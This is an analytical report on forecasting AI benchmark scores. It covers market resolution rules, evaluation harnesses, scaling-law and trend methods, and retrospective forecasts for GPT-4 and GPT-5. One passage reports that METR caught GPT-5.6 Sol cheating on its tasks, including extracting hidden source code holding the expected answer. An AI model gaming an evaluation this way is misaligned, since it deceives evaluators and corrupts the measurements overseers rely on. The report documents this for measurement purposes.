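Relying on an official leaderboard avoids most disputes about sources. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* uses only the benchmark's public leaderboard. The forecaster then has to predict what the maintainers will test as well as what developers will build. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) notes that the maintainers of the original SWE-bench rarely update the official board, though they had just run the current models with their own small agent. Infrequent updates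 make it even easier for a December release to miss a year-end deadline, and a question about a named model might have to wait or end without a result.

A trader on the SWE-Bench Pro market argued that 80% was too far away because OpenAI's recent models had improved so little. Some of the scores behind that argument were reported by OpenAI itself, and such scores don't count on a market that uses only the leaderboard.

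The outcome can also depend on when the leaderboard is read and how ties are handled. For its 2024 contract on the top language model, the exchange Kalshi specified that it would use the leaderboard's rank column at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time and resolve a tie to NO. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 were tied for first. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* borrowed most of Kalshi's rules but split a tie evenly.

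Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* copied its conditions on how a system gets its score from the 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. A system counts if it works within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the people it's compared with. It can use tools and agent software, but the computing can't cost more than a person's wages for doing the same task equally well. If a model had seen the test during training and scored much higher as a result, the organisers could adjust the score or disqualify it.

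These rules exclude pass@k, in which the system makes several attempts and an automatic grader picks one that works. With three independent attempts, a system that solves a task half the time would pass it seven times out of eight. AI Digest excluded pass@k because software engineers don't have the benchmark's hidden tests when they fix a bug. Such rules bring both kinds of forecast closer to what the systems could do in ordinary work, but forecasters also have to guess how the organisers will apply them.

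The source of the reference score also matters. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey's reference score was about 25%, from OpenAI's own test of o3. The research group Epoch AI later resolved the question with its own tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Forecasters who added an expected gain to the reference score therefore started about six points too high. For RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, the survey used Gemini 3 Pro's result on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI noted that two untested models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have done better.

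Developers may not run the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a model solved 75% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since leaving out the tasks that Epoch AI excludes changed GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. Switching to another version of a benchmark makes a bigger difference. In Manifold's 2024 market *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench*, the creator proposed moving from the full set to Verified while the market was open, unless a majority of traders objected. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) resolved at 29.38%, whereas the best score on Verified that December was about 62.2%, according to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench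 Verified score in 2025?*.

### One model with several scores

Agreeing on the model, the benchmark and the source may still leave more than one score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. These are the results on the games that the foundation doesn't publish, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

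| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at its best with the Standard harness. A question on whether Astra would score at least 75% has a different answer for each harness, and so does a question on the best score by the end of that month. ARC Prize calls both 62.7% and 99.9% state-of-the-art scores and plans to keep reporting both kinds of result.

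Two of Barnett's markets had rules that would give opposite answers here. His GPQA market accepted "any method" in OpenAI's first publication, so the 99.9% in the introduction to Astra's launch page would count. His SWE-bench market required "standard testing conditions", which would most naturally mean 62.7%.

OpenAI had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that its own settings were closer to how people use its models. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with settings like those of the Provider Adapter. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare developers fairly. The common interface suits a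 question about which company leads, while OpenAI's settings suit a question about what its customers will be able to do.

Mixing the two harnesses also distorts the trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected TNW's own earlier report, explained that news coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable gain was about 55 points instead of 92. Anyone who extrapolated from the larger gain would have counted 37 points from the change of harness as progress between models.

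AI Digest's cost limit might exclude both of Astra's scores. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 for each completed game. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, enough to pay testers for more than 1,400 completed games, which is probably far more than the test contains.

For GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the disagreement was about cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure it at a success rate of 50%, and caught the model cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted such attempts:

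| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. A question with a threshold of 24 hours would resolve NO under the standard method and YES under the other two. If it required a reliable estimate, it would have no answer. The choice also affects a fixed-date forecast, because a single model with a horizon of over 270 hours could set a record that later models might not beat for some time.

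### Models that never come out

A developer may shelve the model that a question names. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. United Daily News (2026) reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* that Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro the same year and moved on to Gemini 4.

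A question about Gemini 3.5 Pro by name would be void if Google never releases it, but a question about "the next major Gemini model" would apply to Gemini 4 instead. GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because it already exists and OpenAI has tested it. A question that required only a published result could still resolve if OpenAI published the model's scores without releasing it. If OpenAI released a later version under another name, as it might, forecasters would disagree about whether it was the same model.

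OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back for safety reasons, so voiding questions about unreleased models could remove high scores from the record of past forecasts, as well as the low scores of failed models.

Fixed-date questions can also end without a result. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score* (2025) was about OpenAI's best model on 31 December 2025, whichever release that was. An administrator voided it without giving a reason. One risk with such questions is that the publisher may change the index, which combines several benchmarks. FutureSearch has since cited a fifth version of it.

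A developer can also drop the measure a question depends on. Epoch AI reports that AI Digest's question about OpenAI's risk level for persuasion had no result because OpenAI removed the category. OpenAI later stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so a question about its next model's official Verified score would have no score to resolve it.

Question writers should be careful about voiding a question just because no system reached the target. A Manifold question on the first year in which a system scores at least 95% on GPQA has clear rules for verification and human involvement, but it resolves as "Not Applicable" if no system has done so by January 2030. The price for each year is therefore conditional on a system succeeding by then. The question also requires the standard 448-question set, so excellent scores on GPQA Diamond might never count.

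### What a well-formed question must state

- Which systems count, by exact name or by a test that someone can apply on release day, and who decides in a dispute. For a named model, this includes what happens if the company renames it or skips a version.
- Which version of the benchmark and which tasks count, and what happens if the maintainers change them.
- The permitted harness, tools, number of attempts, reasoning effort and cost, and how to count cheating.
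- Whose results count, which one takes priority if they differ, and what happens if nobody runs the test.
- Whether the deadline applies to the model's release, the test or the publication of the score, with an hour and time zone if the source is a live leaderboard.
- Which events void the question, and which ones resolve it NO.

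## Statistical models: predicting from compute and from release date

Converting one forecast into the other requires estimates of the next model's score and of the scores its rivals will reach by the date. Researchers have two main ways to estimate these. They can fit a curve to small models' scores and extend it to the training compute of a planned model, which gives a named-model forecast. Or they can fit a curve to past record scores and extend it to a future date, which gives a fixed-date forecast.

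### Extending a curve from smaller models

To predict a large model's results, a developer trains several small models with the same method and increasing amounts of compute. It then fits a curve to their results and extends it to the compute planned for the large model. This tends to work best for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text or the next piece of a program.

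OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known attempt. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the final loss on its own internal code with a formula of the form

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c.

Here C is the training compute, c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b are positive constants. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and reported that the prediction of GPT-4's loss was highly accurate.

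Few people care about a model's loss on OpenAI's code, so the company also made predictions for HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that, averaged over problems,

−log(pass rate) = a·C^(−b), approximately.

For example, if the left-hand side is 2 for a small model, its typical pass rate is about 14%. If b is 0.10, a thousand times more compute lowers the left-hand side to 1 and raises the typical pass rate to 37%. The pass rate would rise to only 32% if b is 0.08, and to 42% if b is 0.12. A 20% error in b therefore moves the forecast by about five percentage points.

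OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, using the smaller models' results. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI's forecast was for a different quantity from GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67.0%. It left out the hardest problems and averaged the logarithms of pass rates rather than the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 30%.

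On some tests, extending the curve would have given a badly wrong forecast. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Among smaller models, scores fell with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a fall instead of a rise.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to OpenAI's formula for the failures that more compute wouldn't remove, and fits the curve separately for each number of attempts a model gets at a problem. Both a and b increase with more attempts, so a forecaster can't fit the curve to single-attempt scores and apply it to a question that allows ten attempts.

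### Do benchmark scores follow scaling laws?

Benchmark scores often don't follow a predictable trend as a model's loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that the scores, after a suitable transformation, lay close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

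*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. For example, a small model might give the right option 30% and the most likely wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability is spread over the wrong options.

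Many researchers now predict the loss from compute and then the benchmark score from the loss. The second step can be quite dependable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability even if the model's size or architecture changes, provided the pretraining data stay the same. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) warns that sudden jumps in scores complicate the approach, because forecasters usually assume the same relationship between loss and score at every scale.

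*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that, under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute, without using the loss as an intermediate step. This can be reconciled with the 39% because the claim is about controlled conditions. A laboratory that keeps its data and methods the same and increases only the compute has a decent chance of a good forecast. Most people who forecast the next GPT don't know its data, methods or compute, and the laboratory may have changed all three. It may also have changed its post-training, which can raise scores a lot with hardly any extra pretraining compute.

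### Forecasting from other people's models

Outsiders have to use whatever models are public. In his 2024 study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen fitted S-shaped curves to public models from different families. (A family is a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at several sizes.) According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), he found that compute predicted the aggregate score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average, so a single narrow benchmark is harder to forecast.

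Pooling families also has a built-in difficulty. The same compute produces a better model in one family than in another, so it isn't a common scale. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with this by measuring capability directly:

1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
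2. They looked for the weighted averages that best summarise the table, a method called principal component analysis. One such average, PC-1, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.
3. Within each family, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: capability = θ·log(C) + ν. Each family has its own θ and ν. For PC-1, R² was above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit.
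4. They predicted accuracy on a harder test as σ(β·capability + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Here, α and β are the same for every family. (Their full version uses three capability numbers instead of one.)

To test this, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and predicted the scores of the other 30. On tasks that earlier researchers had called unpredictable, their forecasts had a much lower mean squared error than forecasts from compute alone. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results.

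Ruan and colleagues also say that their method precisely predicts GPT-4's performance as an agent. The result is impressive, but they held out only the top tenth of models on each agent benchmark, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

A bigger problem with forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet is that the method needs the model's own scores. It predicted GPT-4's agent score from GPT-4's scores on easier benchmarks. The method is therefore most useful in the days after a release, when somebody has run the cheap tests but not the expensive ones.

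A forecaster could instead extend one family's line from step 3 to a larger amount of compute. Pimpale and colleagues decided against this because it leaves out algorithmic advances between families, so it would underestimate future scores. Llama 2's line, for instance, reflects the methods of 2023, so it would not account for how much more a developer could get from the same compute by 2026.

### Six routes to the best score

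In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues fitted their trends to frontier models because they wanted to forecast the best score at a future date. They compared two inputs, training compute and release date. Each can be used to predict a benchmark score directly, through PC-1, or through a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

The direct route has one step. They fit the curve score = σ(a·x + b) to the frontier models, where x is the date or the logarithm of compute. The other routes have two steps:

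1. Fit a straight line to the frontier models: capability = c·x + d, where capability is PC-1 or Elo.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve from capability to the benchmark: score = σ(e·capability + f). This step uses all the models, on the assumption that a model with a given capability gets about the same score whether or not it set a record.

They first replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have produced the same loss. They made this adjustment because developers often train small models on more text than is efficient, since small models are cheaper to run.

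For the backtest, they used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors on frontier models in percentage points (strictly, root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight):

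| Route to the benchmark | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better input than compute for both two-step routes and a slightly worse one for the direct route. The test was small, with few frontier models in each group, and some of the prediction periods lasted only two months, so it is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B has 1% on the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, while the older Qwen2-72B has 38%. The gap probably has more to do with how the newer model formatted its answers than with its mathematical ability.

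In another of their tests, the date was the worst of four predictors. When they predicted the scores of all the models with an S-shaped curve alone, the error was 14.6 points using the date, 10.2 using compute, 8.0 using Elo and 6.8 using PC-1. Developers release weak models every month alongside strong ones, so the date is a poor guide to how capable an arbitrary model is. Among frontier models, however, the date predicted Elo and PC-1 well, with straight-line fits that had an R² above 0.91. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers a broader range of models, found that release date accounts for only about half the variation in the main capability factor.

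Compute also has the practical drawback that outsiders often don't know it. Of the 51 models in the leaderboard data, 13 had to be excluded, though anyone could download them, because nobody had recorded how much text they were trained on. Developers no longer publish the compute for most leading commercial models. Costa found the same gap in the wider record, where compute and benchmark scores seldom appear together.

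### The forecasts for January 2026

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. Using PC-1 in place of Elo had done better in the backtest, but frontier models were more likely to have an Elo rating than a full set of benchmark scores.

They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For what they call low elicitation, they used deliberately simple agent software with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they had METR's scores for eight models and no high-elicitation data.

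| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low elicitation | Forecast for January 2026, high elicitation | When the best systems reach a high mark (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the expert baseline | 0.73 | – | 1 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

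(Elsewhere in the paper, the SWE-bench figures are 55% and 85%.)

The two SWE-bench forecasts for the same month are 33 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed a similar gap, solving about 33% of the tasks with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public agent. Only the high forecast is about the state of the art. Checking the low one would require running the same simple agent with the models of January 2026. Developers get their launch scores with software they have tuned themselves, so comparing the low forecast with those scores would make it look too pessimistic even if it were exactly right.

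Models with similar Elo ratings can also perform differently on these benchmarks, because appealing to Chatbot Arena's voters is a rather different skill from repairing software. In the paper's data, GPT-4o had a rating of 1285 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1284, so the curve predicts almost the same score for both. But GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33%.

The paper warns that its forecasts may be too low. Most of the models used to fit them had improved through more pretraining, and OpenAI had only just released o1. If reasoning models became the norm, scores could rise faster than the fitted line predicts.

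### How fast the frontier moves

Progress sped up, at least on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into this index and scores 264 models. It uses each model's highest result on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort, so the index measures models with fairly good elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

According to Epoch AI, the record score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The record for models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, uses a different scale and reports a yearly gain similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap is 12.4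 points on the index, so the estimates broadly agree.

The break shows how badly a calendar forecast can fail. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to 1 January 2026 gives about 141, but the record on that date was 155.1, set three weeks earlier by GPT-5.2 Pro. An attentive forecaster would have done better, because o1 had already scored 142.7 in December 2024, above the line's value for a year later. But discarding nearly two years of data because of one or two new models would have been a bold choice.

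Epoch AI fits its trend line to models that set a record when they came out, and its 90% interval is for the next model to do so. Between records, the best score stays flat while the line keeps rising. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it by 1 September, when the line had reached 165.2. For 31 December 2026, the line gives 169.9, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.3. A forecast of the best score on that day should be a little lower, since the latest record will probably be some weeks old.

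Using the line to predict a named model's score is riskier still. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the line for reasoning models was at 143.8 (interval 140.8 to 147.0), but GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. It was OpenAI's largest model, but it wasn't a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1 had already scored five points higher.

METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so forecasters describe its pace by how long it takes to double. METR (2026) published several doubling times in January, when it increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models:

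| Models in the fit | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The last column, calculated from METR's figures, shows how much the choice of starting year matters. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A year later, the frontier would be at about 19, 37 or 92 hours, depending on the row. Recent data reflect current methods better, but there are fewer data points, and a fast year could be partly luck. The match in the top row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new fit.

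The estimated trend also depends on the tasks. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, in line with the long-term trend. METR then raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered its estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, although neither model had changed. The new estimates make GPT-5's horizon 61 times GPT-4's and shorten the doubling time over the 29 months between the models from about 187 days to about 148.

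Some researchers doubt that the growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits METR's data with separate S-shaped curves for base models and for reasoning. These curves predicted that progress from reasoning would be fastest soon after the paper came out, and that growth would then slow unless there was another breakthrough of the same size.

The evidence for this is thin. The S-shaped version fitted best of the three the paper compares, but the comparison used the same few models that the curves were fitted to, and an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential until it starts to bend. The capabilities index showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026, when the record rose at about 15 points a year. The paper could still be right, since an S-shaped curve grows fastest around its turning point, but a forecast that assumed an early slowdown would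 have been too low so far.

### GPT-5 and the wrong amount of compute

To forecast a named model's score from compute, the forecaster first has to guess how much compute the model used, and a wrong guess can make the forecast fail. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

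GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), though OpenAI hasn't published either figure. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow says GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, which would put its total at around 10^26 FLOP. If so, a forecaster who expected GPT-5 to follow the pattern of earlier GPT models would have overestimated its training compute by a factor of more than ten.

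The reason was a change in how developers trained models. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it, called post-training. Reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training performs as well as one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training without reasoning techniques.

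OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the experiments, while Anthropic's models were ahead on coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5. Scaling laws don't account for these business and engineering constraints.

Tracking the compute of the industry's largest training runs would not have helped either, because the largest models were no longer the best ones. The compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most record-setting models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

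The link between compute and performance still held, however. tmychow fitted a curve to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which came out within eight months of each other and so used similar methods. Extending the curve from GPT-4 to ten times its compute gave a prediction that GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded. tmychow did this check after GPT-4.5's release, and applied a curve fitted to Meta's models to one of OpenAI's. But the result suggests that someone who knew GPT-4.5's compute could have made a reasonable forecast.

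### One model predicted both ways

GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a good test case. The forecasts below are retrospective and use scores from the September 2026 edition of the index, but each includes only models released before GPT-5.

**From compute.** GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, a gain of 11.4 points for ten times more compute. Some of that gain came from two years of better methods, but this calculation attributes all of it to compute. The next model is expected to use 10^27 FLOP, up from 10^26, so adding another 11.4 points gives a forecast of 149.1.

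Both earlier scores are uncertain, and extending the line magnifies their errors. If those errors are independent, they give the forecast a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The compute figure is also uncertain. If the forecaster thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is within a factor of three of 10^27, this contributes a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the combined standard deviation is 6.9.

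The forecast from **release date** fits a straight line to the scores of the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. The line rises by 14.4 points a year and reaches 150.5 on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out. The 90% interval allows for the scatter around the line and for having only five data points.

| Forecast of GPT-5's score (illustration) | Central estimate | 90% interval |
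|---|---|---|
| From compute, uncertain around 10^27 FLOP | 149.1 | 137.7 to 160.5 |
| From compute, assumed to be exactly 10^27 FLOP | 149.1 | 142.6 to 155.5 |
| From release date, with the date known | 150.5 | 146.5 to 154.5 |
| Actual score | 150.0 | – |

Both central estimates are within a point of the result, but the interval from compute is almost three times as wide as the one from the date. Most of the extra width comes from not knowing the compute.

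The comparison favors predicting from release date, because a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance when GPT-5 would come out. At 14.4 points a year, a standard deviation of three months in the release date widens the interval from about 4 points on either side to about 7. The line also assumes that the new model will set a record, which GPT-5 did but GPT-4.5 didn't. Neither problem affects a forecast of the best score by a fixed date, because the date is given and some model will hold the record.

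The forecast from compute was close, but it assumed that GPT-5 used ten times GPT-4.5's compute, when it probably used less than GPT-4.5. Entering the true figure into the same line in July 2025 would have given a forecast below 137.6, more than 12 points too low. Allowing for the tenfold saving in pretraining would have made up most of the difference, but Epoch AI published its estimate of that saving seven weeks after GPT-5 came out.

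## Forecasts and markets on the next named model

Predicting a model's score before its release is a harder test than fitting a curve to the score afterward. Few such predictions have been published, and the best documented are for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2026, traders also bet real money on the first score that an upcoming model would get on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

### GPT-4 on MMLU

Stephen McAleese published *GPT-4 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model. His clearest forecast was for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. OpenAI had disclosed very little about GPT-4, so he started from a guess about its hardware:

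1. He assumed 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for one to six months. The median came to 5.63 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's training compute.
2. DeepMind's 2022 research on its Chinchilla model gives the most efficient model size for an amount of compute. From this, McAleese settled on 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.
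3. He put both into DeepMind's formula for the loss, L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. This gave 1.873, against 2.002 for GPT-3.
4. He fitted a straight line to the losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models, and read off 78.9% for GPT-4.

In *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, McAleese gave his prediction of GPT-4's MMLU score as 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and he called the prediction fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the true value. A commenter objected that he should have compared error rates. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get about a fifth of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so he overestimated its errors by roughly 50%. Comparing error rates is better when scores are this close to 100%. Still, his forecast was about 7 points too low, while a forecast that GPT-4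 would only match the record at the time, 75.2%, would have been 11 points too low.

Most of the error came from the first step. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, four times McAleese's estimate. With four times the compute, enough to double both the parameters and the training text, his formulas give a loss of 1.838 and a score of 85.9%.

That is closer than the line could be expected to get. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had almost the same loss, but their MMLU scores were 16 points apart, and the line misses GPT-3 by nearly nine points even though GPT-3 was one of the five models used to fit it. The line also gives impossible scores above 100% at losses below about 1.77. With the right compute, McAleese could easily have been several points too high or too low.

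### GPT-5 on METR's tasks

In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a median forecast of 2.75 hours for GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% success rate. He didn't estimate the model's compute. When he posted the forecast, he expected GPT-5 to be released within three weeks.

He began with o3, which had a horizon of 1.5 hours and had come out about four months before GPT-5 was due. On the faster trend since 2024, horizons doubled every four months, so GPT-5 would reach three hours. He subtracted 15 minutes to get 2.75 hours, because of early reports about GPT-5, disappointing results from Claude Opus 4, and doubts about how well METR's tasks could measure long horizons. His original forecast was 45 minutes longer, at 3.5 hours, because he had mistakenly thought o3's horizon was two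 hours.

METR first measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, so Greenblatt's forecast was 20% too high, or about one month of progress at the rate he assumed. A commenter noted that GPT-5 would have reached 2 hours 41 minutes without spurious failures, within four minutes of Greenblatt's median.

Another commenter had converted Greenblatt's forecast of a 2.75-hour horizon into a score of 78% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, using the past relationship between the two measures. The commenter's own guess was in the low 80s, because scores had been rising by about 3.5 points a month. OpenAI reported about 75%. The converted forecast was too high partly because the horizon turned out shorter than Greenblatt expected. According to a later comment, an agent called TRAE had already reached 75% in June, so the new model roughly matched an existing record.

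Peter Wildeford reported in *GPT-5* that his forecasting model had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. That prediction was about 27% too high.

### The same forecasts on new tasks

In January 2026, METR re-estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, which made both forecasts too low instead of too high. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimates changed mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. METR had increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though it had timed people on only five of the 31.

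The new tasks also raised METR's estimate for o3, the model Greenblatt had started from. This table repeats his method from METR's o3 figure on each set of tasks, with the same doubling and the same proportional cut:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3, measured | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5, measured (95% interval) | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Greenblatt's forecast of 165 minutes | 20% too high | 23% too low |
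| His method, from METR's o3 figure | 172 minutes, 25% too high | 222 minutes, 4% too high |

His forecast of the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to o3's was therefore more accurate on the new tasks than his forecast in minutes. He predicted 1.83, and the ratio was 1.47 on the old tasks and 1.77 on the new ones. A forecaster who worries that the tasks will change can predict a ratio instead, provided that the testers measure both models on the new tasks.

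A forecaster could have overcorrected by applying the 89-day doubling time from the new tasks to the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5. That gives a forecast of about 290 minutes for GPT-5, more than a third too high.

Both of METR's intervals for GPT-5 contain Greenblatt's forecast of 165 minutes, so we can't tell from these measurements whether the forecast was too high, too low or almost exactly right.

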